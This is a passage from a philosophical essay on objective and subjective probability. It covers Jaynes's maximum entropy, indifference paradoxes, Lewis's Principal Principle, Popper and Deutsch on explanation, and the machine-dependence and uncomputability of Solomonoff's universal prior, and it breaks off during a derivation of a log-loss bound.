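| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.218 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.380 |

For a single toss, the differences are small. Van Enk points out that the second and third columns have wide margins of error (0.342 has a standard deviation of 0.196), so there is little point in arguing over which figure for a six is most reasonable. But the margins matter for bets on more than one toss. His Bayesian learner gives two sixes in a row a probability of 0.342² + 0.196², or about 0.155, because a first six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Squaring Jaynes's figure gives 0.12, but Jaynes conceded that his solution applied only to a single toss.

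Bayes' rule can also produce Jaynes's figures. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) shows that if we start out certain that a die is fair and condition on a long series of tosses having averaged 4.5, the probabilities for any given toss in that series approach Jaynes's six figures. However, Jaynes asked about the next toss. Someone certain that the die was fair would attribute the odd average to luck and still give each face a probability of 1/6 on a toss outside the series.

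So "the same information" has to include more than the average, such as whether we are sure the die is fair or have no idea how it is weighted. Jaynes could accept this, since he had dealt with a similar case. Suppose a chemist finds a jar with no label, and one small sample of the contents dissolves in water. Laplace's rule gives the next sample a probability of only 2/3 of dissolving, but any chemist would expect all the rest to dissolve. Jaynes argued that an even spread over the possible chances suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, as with a coin, so it does not represent complete ignorance. A person who doesn't know even that should put far more weight on the chances near 0 and near 1, and after one success she should strongly expect another.

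An objectivist could therefore say that the four people who saw three heads gave the next head different probabilities perhaps because they had different information about the coin. That may often be true of real disagreements. But if every difference between priors counts as a difference in information, no one can violate Jaynes's requirement, so it can't rule out the gambler either.

### The cube factory

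When the information does not favour any of the alternatives, maximum entropy makes them all equally probable. This is the old principle of indifference, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a well-known problem for it. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of between 0 and 2 cm. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm? Half the possible lengths are in that range, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But the possible volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so the answer also seems to be 1/8, even though the question and the information are the same.

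Jaynes answered an older paradox of this kind, which Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. A long straw falls at random across a circle. What is the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over the straw's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the angles at which the straw crosses the edge, and 1/4 if we spread it evenly over the possible midpoints of the part inside the circle.

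Jaynes (1973) noticed in *The Well-Posed Problem* that Bertrand had not specified the circle's exact size or position. If the problem has an answer, it must be the same for a slightly smaller circle, or for one slightly to the left. Only 1/2 meets this condition. Jaynes and a colleague then dropped broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the distribution of chord lengths he had derived. He concluded that people had misapplied indifference, which should hold between problems that we cannot tell apart with the information we have, rather than between events that merely look alike.

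Jaynes's approach also works for some cube factories. If we know nothing about the scale of a quantity, changing the units should make no difference. Jaynes showed that we must then give equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. Suppose the sides range from 1/4 cm to 2 cm. The ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 1 and from 1 to 2 each get probability 1/3, so a side of at most 1 cm has probability 2/3. The volumes range from 1/64 to 8 cubic cm, which is nine doublings, and six of them lie below 1. A volume of at most 1 cubic cm therefore also has probability 2/3, so length and volume no longer give conflicting answers.

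But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube. The side can be halved forever, and if every halving gets the same weight, the total is infinite. If we set a minimum size and lower it towards 0, the probability that the side is at most 1 cm approaches 1. Also, someone who knows that no side is longer than 2 cm is not completely ignorant of the scale. So Jaynes's method solves a slightly different problem from van Fraassen's.

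Jaynes acknowledged that he could not solve every problem of this kind. In one of them, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and the task is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if we assume a uniform distribution over the share of wine, but 1/3 if we assume one over the ratio of water to wine. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could respect all of its symmetries.

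Others doubt that Jaynes solved even Bertrand's problem. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel classes Jaynes's reply as an attempt to show that the problem is well posed. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) reports an experiment that supports a symmetry argument but gives a different solution from Jaynes's. It concludes that the answer still depends on how the straws are selected, which would limit Jaynes's result to one way of dropping them.

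Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. If we know nothing about the cubes, we are as ignorant about whether the side is under 1 cm as about whether it is under half a centimetre, so Norton would give both the same "ignorance" value. Two such probabilities can't in general be equal, because the probability of a range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

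Norton's proposal would save the uniqueness thesis, since there could be exactly one right attitude towards the cubes. But a Bayesian learner could not start from that attitude, because Bayes' rule requires a number. Solomonoff's universal prior supplies numbers, but it has a different version of the problem.

### Chances in the world

Lewis's kind of objectivist has less need of a rule for assigning probabilities in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an ordinary example of a probability claim: a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. This looks like a fact about radium that would hold even if nobody had ever thought about it. Philosophers call such a probability a chance, and a person's degree of belief her credence.

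In a 1980 paper, "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance", Lewis connected the two with what he called the Principal Principle:

$$C(A \mid \text{the chance of } A \text{ is } x, \text{ and } E) = x$$

C stands for any reasonable prior, and E for any other admissible evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. If Anna is certain that a radium atom has a 0.0004 chance of decaying this year, her credence that it will decay should be 0.0004. Learning that the atom is a thousand years old, or that its neighbour decayed yesterday, should not change her credence. A reliable report from next year that the atom did decay would be inadmissible, and she should believe it.

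The restriction to admissible evidence matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a counter beside a radioactive source clicks once a minute on average. The chance of no clicks in the first minute is about 0.37. But if Anna learns that there were exactly three clicks in the first two minutes, her credence that none of them came in the first minute should be 1/8, whatever the average rate. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, uses the general form of this example to argue that probabilities express logical inference and need not correspond to physical causes. Lewis can agree that her credence should be 1/8, because the two-minute total is inadmissible evidence about the first minute.

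The Principle also explains how people learn about chances. Suppose Anna thinks that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3, and finds the two equally likely. Her credence in heads is the average, 0.5. If the coin then lands heads three times, the Principle tells her that the probability of this evidence is 0.343 if the chance is 0.7 and 0.027 if it is 0.3. By Bayes' rule she should now be about 93 per cent confident that the chance is 0.7, and her credence in another head rises to 0.67. Coherence alone doesn't require any of this, since without the Principle Anna could be certain that the chance of heads is 0.7 and still give heads a credence of 0.1.

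Lewis called his paper a subjectivist's guide because he was a subjectivist, at least about credence. He took probability to be a measure of reasonable partial belief, but saw no reason for subjectivists to reject chance. Scientists use both concepts, and people have beliefs about chances, such as the chance that an atom will decay. He also thought that the Principle captured everything we know about chance, and that we can therefore understand even objective chance only through the credences it makes reasonable. De Finetti would have rejected Lewis's guide because he denied that chances exist.

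Jaynes called belief in chances an example of the Mind Projection Fallacy, in which people mistake their own ignorance for a property of nature. He argued that an experiment could show only that nobody has found a cause for an atom's decay, not that it has none. A deterministic mechanism could produce the same frequencies of decay that physicists attribute to chance. These points are fair, but they show only that chances are hard to establish. A physicist who believes in chances because they are part of her best theory of the atom is not simply projecting her ignorance onto nature.

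If Lewis was right about chance, the gambler cannot accept that the coin has the same chance of heads on every toss, whatever came before, and still give a fourth head a probability of 1/5 after three heads. Any reasonable weighting of the possible chances would make the fourth head at least as probable as the first. But if he believes that each head lowers the coin's chance of landing heads again, the Principle supports his predictions, and his mistake is about how coins behave. The Principle also leaves open how much weight Anna should give to each possible chance before the first toss. So a person can accept everything Lewis wrote about chance and remain a permissivist.

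### Knowledge without a knowing subject

Popper argued in a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", that scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments, which exist in books and journals and do not depend on anyone's state of mind. He therefore thought that discussions of credences were about the wrong thing. He imagined a disaster that destroys all our machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but leaves the libraries and our ability to learn from them. After much suffering, people could rebuild their world. If the disaster also destroyed the libraries, civilization might not return for thousands of years. Everyone's beliefs are the same in the two cases, so Popper concluded that the libraries contain something more than beliefs.

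He also thought that theories have properties that nobody gave them. People invented the sequence of whole numbers, but they discovered prime numbers and are still working on problems about them. Similarly, a theory may have a consequence that its author would have denied, or an error that no reader will ever notice.

Popper denied that scientists should look for probable theories. "It will rain tomorrow" is more probable than "it will rain tomorrow between two and three o'clock", because it says less. A scientist who wanted only high probability would say as little as possible. Popper wanted bold theories that rule out a lot and so could turn out to be wrong.

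Deutsch argues against the idea that learning means getting better at predicting observations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but never explains anything. It could tell engineers that a spaceship they had designed would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and how to prevent it. A Solomonoff learner is much like this oracle, because its output is a probability for the next observation. One of its programs may simulate the whole universe and so, in some sense, contain general relativity, but extracting the theory could be as hard as discovering it by studying the world.

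In a short post in 2014, Deutsch added an argument from negation. "The Sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation, whereas "the Sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing. However much the first has of what scientists value, the second has none. Probabilities don't behave like this, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. He also pointed out that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other as they stand, so the two together have probability zero, although they make up most of our deepest knowledge of physics.

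Bayesians reply that explanations still have to be ranked. Lord Kelvin explained the Sun's heat by supposing that the Sun was slowly shrinking under its own weight, which is as much an explanation as fusion is. Criticism rarely rules out every explanation but one, and in the meantime people have to decide which theory to build on and which experiment to fund. Someone who consistently relies on one explanation more than another is behaving as if she had degrees of confidence, so the arguments of Ramsey and Savage apply to her. A Bayesian can grant that scientists value content as well as probability, since she needs probability only to compare rival explanations, which can both be good.

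A Bayesian can account for Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, because a theory that could fit any observation gains less support from what is observed than a theory that predicted it. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons and implies that they are reversed in the southern hemisphere. A myth about a grieving goddess could fit reversed seasons just as easily as identical ones. If the myth gives each pattern a probability of 1/2 and the tilt gives reversed seasons a probability close to 1, then seeing reversed seasons roughly doubles the odds of the tilt over the myth.

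This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that science can do without rankings, though Popper's followers can still deny that the rankings must be probabilities. Bayes' rule can also rank only explanations that somebody has already thought of. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by including every program from the start. Popper's libraries are a useful corrective to the subjectivist picture of a learner who has only her own observations, since most of what any scientist knows came from other people. A strict subjectivist will answer that reading a book is also an observation, but she can hardly deny that what the book says, and whether it is true, does not depend on how confident she is.

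### Subjectively objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, takes Jaynes as his model and calls probability "subjectively objective". Suppose a lottery sells a hundred million tickets, one of which will win. If that is all you know, the probability that your ticket wins is one in a hundred million. This probability describes your partial information, but you can't improve your prospects by deciding to believe in a higher one.

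A man whose prior gives his own ticket a 0.9 probability of winning would be as coherent as you are, and by his own standards he would be foolish to change his mind.

Yudkowsky concedes to the subjectivist that probabilities exist only in minds, and that no one can judge between you and the man with the ticket without using a prior. You each have to judge the other by your own prior. You also can't learn from the draw which probability was correct, because it shows only whether the ticket won.

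The subjectivist concedes to the objectivist that the result of the draw does not depend on what anybody believes, and that people do not get to choose which probability is right given their information. He also denies that all priors are equally good, because the fact that other minds could have started with different priors gives you no reason to think theirs are as good as yours. He maintains that the probability really is one in a hundred million and that a man who thinks otherwise is wrong.

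The significance of the second concession depends on what "given information" includes. If it includes only the number of tickets, the claim is as strong as Jaynes's and requires a rule for deriving probabilities from information that also works for the cube factory. If it also includes the person's prior, then one in a hundred million is correct given your prior and 0.9 is correct given his, and a permissivist can agree. Yudkowsky writes the two probabilities as conditional on different backgrounds, which fits the weaker reading, though he then calls only one of them right.

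The man's ticket will almost certainly lose. A loss is about ten times as probable under your estimate as under his, so it is evidence against his estimate. But he had allowed for a one in ten chance of losing and may put the loss down to bad luck. His confidence in his next ticket will depend on the rest of his prior.

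## Does Solomonoff's prior give everyone the same starting point?

The man with the lottery ticket can defend his 0.9 because Bayes' rule works with any prior. Supporters of Solomonoff induction think they can rule out this defence. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that a learner who has observed nothing has no experience on which to base a personal prior, so the first prior must be objective, and they propose the universal prior. People's beliefs then diverge as they observe different things, and what a woman believes at thirty can serve as her subjective prior for the next problem. On this view, two people with the same complete record would have the same probabilities, as Jaynes required.

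The universal prior also does better than the principle of indifference on problems like the cube factory, because it gives weight to individual hypotheses that a program can describe, such as "every side is 1.5 cm". Adding a short instruction to cube the number turns a program for the length into a program for the volume, so the weight changes by at most a limited factor. Rathmanner and Hutter report that such changes of description leave the prior approximately the same. The main argument that the choice of universal machine doesn't matter has the same form.

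### The invariance theorem

The universal prior weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the length depends on the machine. If A and B are both universal machines, B can run an interpreter for A, which is a program that runs any program written for A as A would. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, putting it in front of a program for A gives a program for B that prints the same thing and is 200 bits longer. So if the shortest program for some pattern takes 1,000 bits on A, the shortest on B takes at most 1,200. Similarly, if an interpreter for B that runs on A is 300 bits long, the shortest program on A is at most 300 bits longer than the shortest on B. The lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines therefore never differ by more than 300 bits, whatever the pattern.

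This is the invariance theorem. The length of the shortest program for a pattern is called its Kolmogorov complexity, although Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently. A similar result holds for probabilities. Each program for A has a counterpart on B with 2^(-200) times its weight, so B's prior gives any record at least 2^(-200) times the probability that A's prior gives it. One prior dominates another if it always assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability, and any two universal priors dominate each other.

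The theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be. Markus Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). If we toss a coin a million times and write the results as a string of bits, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for the string that is much shorter than the string itself, so the string's probability is about 2^(-1,000,000). But we can define a bad machine that prints the string if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2. The theorem still holds, but the constant is large because an interpreter for the bad machine on the ordinary one has to contain the string, which takes about a million bits. An interpreter in the other direction takes one bit.

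Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is more reassuring if we choose the machines before the data. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But for any fixed sequence, such as everything anyone has observed up to today, we can find two machines on which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

### Ten zeros and "grue"

Two machines can lead to opposite predictions over far fewer bits. Suppose a learner has seen ten zeros and considers two hypotheses: that the zeros go on forever, and that every bit after the tenth is a 1. On machine A, the first hypothesis takes 5 bits to program and the second takes 15. On machine B, the lengths are reversed.

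| | "All zeros" | "Ten zeros, then ones" | Odds after ten zeros | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 5 bits | 15 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "all zeros" | 0.999 |
| Machine B | 15 bits | 5 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "ten zeros, then ones" | 0.001 |

A difference of 10 bits is a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Both hypotheses gave the ten zeros probability 1, so the evidence doesn't change the prior odds.

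Machine B is easy to build: it runs any program as A would, but flips every bit of the output from the eleventh on. A program that prints all zeros on A prints ten zeros followed by ones on B, and vice versa, so the lengths of the shortest programs for these two sequences swap. B is also universal, because we can make it print anything by giving it a program that prints the flipped version on A.

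The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1955, before Solomonoff published his theory. He called an object "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not been observed yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first predicts that the next emerald will be green, and the second that it will be blue. Goodman argued that which word is simpler depends on the language. To us "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions observation, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and otherwise bleen".

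*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies Goodman's point to universal machines and calls machines like B "gruesome". But A and B are completely symmetric. To a programmer who has always used B, A is the machine that reverses its output after the tenth bit. The same interpreter, a string of bits that means "run what follows, then reverse everything after the tenth bit", makes A behave like B and B behave like A, because on B it undoes the reversal. In our example it need only be 10 bits long.

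Neth concludes that Solomonoff's framework gives us no reason to expect another zero unless we have a principled reason to prefer the natural machine. The two learners' predictions may converge with more data, but that doesn't help anyone who has to bet on the eleventh bit.

### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, showed exactly how much freedom the choice of machine allows. We can think of a hypothesis as a small machine that turns coin tosses into output. "Always 1" ignores its tosses and prints 1s, and "fair coin" copies its tosses to the output. A universal machine has a code for every such small machine. When it reads the code, it behaves like that machine for the rest of its input. If coin tosses determine the input, a three-bit code comes up with probability 1/8. The universal prior is therefore

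$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,\nu_i(x)$$

where ν_i(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the record x, and ℓ(c_i) is the length of its code. This is an ordinary Bayes mixture in which the length of a code determines the prior weight.

Wood and colleagues also proved the converse. If a set of weights are all positive, add up to at most 1, and can be approximated from below by a computer, then some universal machine has codes that produce exactly those weights. For example, a hypothesis with a weight of 1/8 gets a three-bit code. A weight of 5/8 is 1/2 plus 1/8, so that hypothesis gets both a one-bit code and a three-bit code.

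The learner who watched the device print 1111 gave "always 1", "alternating 1, 0" and "fair coin" the weights 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2. A Solomonoff learner could start with the same weights if its machine had codes of three, four and one bits for these hypotheses, which would leave 5/16 to share among all others. It could instead start with the second learner's weight for "always 1", only 1/64, if its machine had a six-bit code for that hypothesis.

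Someone very like the gambler could also use Solomonoff's prior. His rule for expecting tails after heads is computable, so some universal machine gives it a weight of 0.99. A learner who uses that machine and sees three heads in a row assigns a probability of at most 0.36 to a fourth. The question of which universal machine is right is therefore the question of which prior is right, which permissivists and defenders of the uniqueness thesis already disagreed about. The main restriction is that every hypothesis on the list must get some weight, which excludes the person who is certain that a coin is fair.

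These results also weaken the claim that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Short programs get more weight because Solomonoff feeds the machine with tosses of a fair coin, so each extra bit halves the probability. But in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg showed that any computable source of random bits gives the same class of priors, provided that we let the machine vary and the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 1s then has a weight of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while a program of a single 0 has a weight of 0.1. Although the longer program gets more weight, this coin gives the same class of priors as a fair one.

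Every one of these priors still favours short programs on some machine, but this is a weak defence because any prior favours what is short in some code. We can always assign short codes to whatever the prior makes probable. The gambler gives the sequence HTHT a probability of 1/10 and HHHH a probability of 1/120. In a code built to match his prior, HTHT takes about 3.3 bits and HHHH about 6.9, so alternation is simple by his standards. For Anna, who spread her belief evenly over the coin's possible chances, HHHH takes about 2.3 bits and HTHT about 4.9. A rule to prefer the simpler sequence would therefore leave the gambler favouring HTHT and Anna favouring HHHH.

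The universal prior's known successes come from domination and don't seem to depend on simplicity. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the exact guarantee: the universal prior assigns any record at least 2^(-K) times the probability that a hypothesis assigns it, where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest description. Replacing 2^(-K) with any other positive weight would also ensure domination, with a different constant. Wood and colleagues found that some priors dominate every hypothesis on the list without coming from any universal machine. One way to make such a prior is to change a universal prior so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. No universal machine gives these probabilities, because some of its programs stop before they print anything. Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's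 priors are useful. Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to domination as an explanation of good prediction.

A weak form of Occam's razor still holds. If the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight above one in a thousand. There are infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many have short descriptions in any given language, so every learner must treat almost all very complicated hypotheses as very improbable. But this applies equally to A and B, and it doesn't determine what anyone should expect after ten zeros.

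### The search for a natural machine

The obvious response is that some machines are more natural than others. Rathmanner and Hutter first suggest measuring programs in the basic instruction language of a real processor. A programmer could invent a language in which one short command prints a long random string, but once compiled into basic instructions, the program would contain the whole string. However, someone could also build the string into the processor, which would recreate the bad machine.

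They therefore propose to count a machine as natural if a reference machine that everyone accepts has a short interpreter for it. They admit that no such reference machine exists, and that looking for the most natural one is circular. But they think the choice hardly matters, because they assume any two natural machines have short interpreters for each other.

The test rules out the bad machine, whose interpreter takes about a million bits, but not B. The instruction to reverse everything after the tenth bit is short in any ordinary programming language, and A and B have equally short interpreters for each other. We could require interpreters of fewer than ten bits, but few pairs of real programming languages would pass.

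Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He noticed that the bad machine can easily imitate the ordinary one but the reverse is hard, and he hoped that unnatural machines would be hard to imitate in general. Suppose we toss a coin for the first bit of a universal machine's program. The machine that reads the rest of the program may differ from the one we started with. The bad machine becomes the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary machine becomes the bad one only after reading a particular string of about a million bits. If we keep tossing, and allow only steps that lead to universal machines, we get a random walk from machine to machine. Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, whatever the starting point. These shares, called a stationary distribution, would measure how natural each machine is, and we could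 use them to weight the priors of all the machines in an average.

He proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof uses an endless series of machines, in which the first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If a machine reads only 0s, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. A walk that enters the series may therefore never come back, and its share of time at any given machine shrinks to zero.

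A second proof shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every machine by some computable rule that we can undo, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. This doesn't change which machines turn into which. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give any string the same probability as every string we could relabel it as. There are infinitely many of those, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The cube factory had the same problem when every halving of the side got the same weight.

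Müller found smaller sets of machines that do have a stationary distribution. But relabelling the outputs of any such set gives another set that also has one, and he saw no reason to call either the natural one. Our machine B is a relabelled version of A. He concluded that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. Similarly, a physicist who records the state of a gas as a string of bits can list either the particles' positions or their velocities first, and the choice affects how complex the state appears.

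This last conclusion goes beyond what Müller proved, because it assumes that no way of turning the world into strings is better than any other. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, denies this and makes the universe the reference machine. He defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. This would rule out the bad machine, since a memory that holds a million random bits takes up space. It might even separate "green" from "grue", because a lamp that changes colour after ten flashes needs a counter, unlike one that stays green.

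Özkural also proposes six other measures, based on energy or on energy multiplied by time, and they may not rank messages in the same order. A more serious difficulty is that the laws of physics determine which machines are possible and how small they can be. We learned those laws by induction, so a learner who has not observed anything yet can't use them. Someone who already believes in a shared physical world may accept a prior based on that world, but she can't then use the prior to justify her belief in it.

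Solomonoff might not have wanted a solution. According to Özkural, he found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary feature of his theory. Özkural agrees that hard problems require prior knowledge, but would store it in a separate memory and keep the machine objective. That is reasonable, but it again requires an objective machine.

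### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the learner's predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic reason in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted a universal method to meet two conditions. It should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise it is hardly a method. He proved that no method meets both. In Sterkenburg's simplified version the proof goes like this:

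1. Take any computable predictor and calculate the probability it gives to the first bit being 1.
2. If the probability is more than 1/2, make the first bit a 0. Otherwise make it a 1.
3. Add this bit to the record, calculate the next prediction, and choose the next bit in the same way. Continue forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because steps 1 to 3 are a program for it.
5. The predictor never gives the bit that actually comes a probability of more than 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

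Anna's rule of succession fails in this way on a very simple sequence. She starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. Her probability for another 1 rises to 2/3, so the second bit is a 0, which returns her to 1/2. The sequence continues as 101010…, and after a million bits she is no closer to recognizing the pattern. A better rule might recognize alternation, but the same recipe would produce a different sequence that defeats that rule.

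One of Solomonoff's proposals was a Bayes mixture of all computable hypotheses. This mixture detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, meaning those whose probabilities can be calculated by a program that always finishes.

Levin avoided this problem by putting more on the list. His idea is easier to see with programs that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. No computable list can contain all the programs that always finish and no others. Given any computable list of programs that always finish, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs program n on n, and adds 1. It always finishes, but it differs from the first program on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. If the list may also contain programs that run forever, the new program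 can be on it, at number 57, say. On input 57 it then runs itself and never finishes, so it never produces an answer that would have to be one more than itself.

For probabilities, Levin allowed hypotheses whose programs may stop printing, and required only that a computer can approximate the probability of each record from below. Mathematicians call such hypotheses semi-computable semi-measures. A program can list them all. A universal prior is a mixture of all the hypotheses on this list, and is itself on the list.

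A computer can approximate the probabilities of whole records from below, but not the predictions. Suppose it could approximate both. We could then show the learner a run of 1s and keep calculating until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the learner can learn "always 1". The estimates can only rise, so the true probability is above 1/2 too. We then insert a 0, go back to 1s until the estimate is above 1/2 again, and keep repeating this. The result is a computable sequence in which the learner gives every inserted 0 a probability of less than 1/2. But a Solomonoff learner learns every computable sequence, so it would eventually give these 0s high probabilities. This is a contradiction, so no computer can approximate the predictions from below.

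The predictions are only limit-computable, which means a computer's guesses eventually settle on the right value, but there is no general way to tell when. Someone who has to predict tomorrow's weather must stop calculating at some point. If she stops according to a computable rule, her predictor is computable, and Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that defeats it. Extending the list to all limit-computable hypotheses doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument applies to them too, and to every higher level of uncomputability.

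Levin's definition can be seen as the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, but Sterkenburg thinks one could equally say that it fails both. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. He is also sceptical of using Solomonoff's prior as an ideal for real learners to approximate. Any computable method approximates the universal prior on some machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He thinks people would do better to examine the assumptions behind their own methods. Neth adds that computable approximations, unlike the exact priors, need not converge with more data.

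### What a defender can still claim

A Solomonoff learner's predictions could still be the right standard even though nobody can compute them. Philosophers often study norms that no real person could meet, such as logical omniscience. The objection about the choice of machine is more damaging, because it would apply even to a learner with unlimited time and memory.

A defender can reply that the theory at least reduces many choices to one. Anna needs a new prior for every coin, die or unlabelled jar. A Solomonoff learner picks a machine once and then has a probability for every record she could observe. Rathmanner and Hutter think a fixed reference machine would be worth having even if it were not the best one. If people agreed on a machine, as they did on the metre, they would all have the same prior, but this would not show that someone who started from B had made a mistake.

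The theory also excludes some priors that coherence alone allows. The original gambler put all his belief in one rule, so no run of heads could make him give it up. A Solomonoff learner who gives the same rule a weight of 0.99 must still give some weight to every other hypothesis. Suppose she gives "always heads" a weight of 0.001. The gambler's rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of about one in 40 million, so after ten heads her confidence in the rule is below 0.003 per cent. She may still expect tails on the eleventh toss if her machine has a short enough program for "ten heads, then tails".

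## Does shared evidence bring different priors to agreement?

The standard Bayesian reply to the worry that priors are arbitrary is that the prior matters less as evidence comes in, so people who started far apart end up with much the same beliefs. After three heads in a row, Anna gave a fourth a probability of 0.80, while the person who started as if they had already updated an even spread on 9 heads and 9 tails gave it 0.57. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, their probabilities for another head would be 0.70 and 0.67. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, both would be 0.70.

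But the person who was certain that the coin was fair still gives the next head a probability of 0.50, and no number of tosses will change that. So the reply needs a condition on the priors, which the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supplied in 1962.

### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Suppose two people with priors p and p′ watch the same endless sequence of outcomes. The theorem requires p to be absolutely continuous with respect to p′, which means that p′ gives a positive probability to every event that p does. "Event" covers facts about the whole endless sequence, such as "exactly half of the tosses land heads in the long run". If the condition holds, and E_n stands for the first n outcomes, then with probability 1 according to p,

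$$\sup_{A}\,\bigl|\,p(A \mid E_n) - p'(A \mid E_n)\,\bigr| \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty$$

The expression on the left is the largest disagreement between the two people about any event A. So the theorem implies that their opinions about the entire future will converge, not just their opinions about the next toss.

The condition is correspondingly strong. Anna and the man who is certain that the coin is fair don't meet it, even though both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability. He is certain that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. She spread her belief over infinitely many values, so she gives that exact value probability zero. If the coin is fair, her probability of heads on the next toss will approach his, but her probability that the long-run frequency is exactly 1/2 will stay at 0 while his stays at 1.

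The phrase "according to p" matters too, because each person uses their own prior to predict how the disagreement will end. Suppose Bea puts half her belief on an exactly fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over the possible biases. She gives every event at least half the probability that the certain man gives it, so his prior meets the condition with respect to hers. He can therefore be certain that she will come round to his view. Bea can't be certain that they will agree, because she thinks there is an even chance that the coin is biased. If it is, she will eventually be almost sure of it while he goes on denying it.

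Universal priors meet the condition. Any two of them dominate each other, so neither gives probability zero to an event to which the other gives positive probability. The universal prior also dominates every computable hypothesis. Sterkenburg uses this to show that if a computable random process produces the data, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1 according to that process. He also reports that for any two Solomonoff learners there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. The theorem implies that those sequences have probability zero, but they can still occur.

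### What a bad prior can cost

Domination also gives a guarantee that holds for every sequence of observations, not just with probability 1. Log loss measures how badly a learner has predicted. It is the sum, over all her predictions, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 1/2 adds one bit and 1/1,024 adds ten.

Multiplying together the probabilities that a learner gave to each outcome in turn yields the probability that she gave to the whole record. Her total loss is therefore minus the logarithm of that one number. Now suppose that her prior ξ is a Bayes mixture in which some hypothesis ν has weight w. The mixture is a sum, and one of its terms is w times ν(x), so ξ(x) can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

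$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) \,+\, \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

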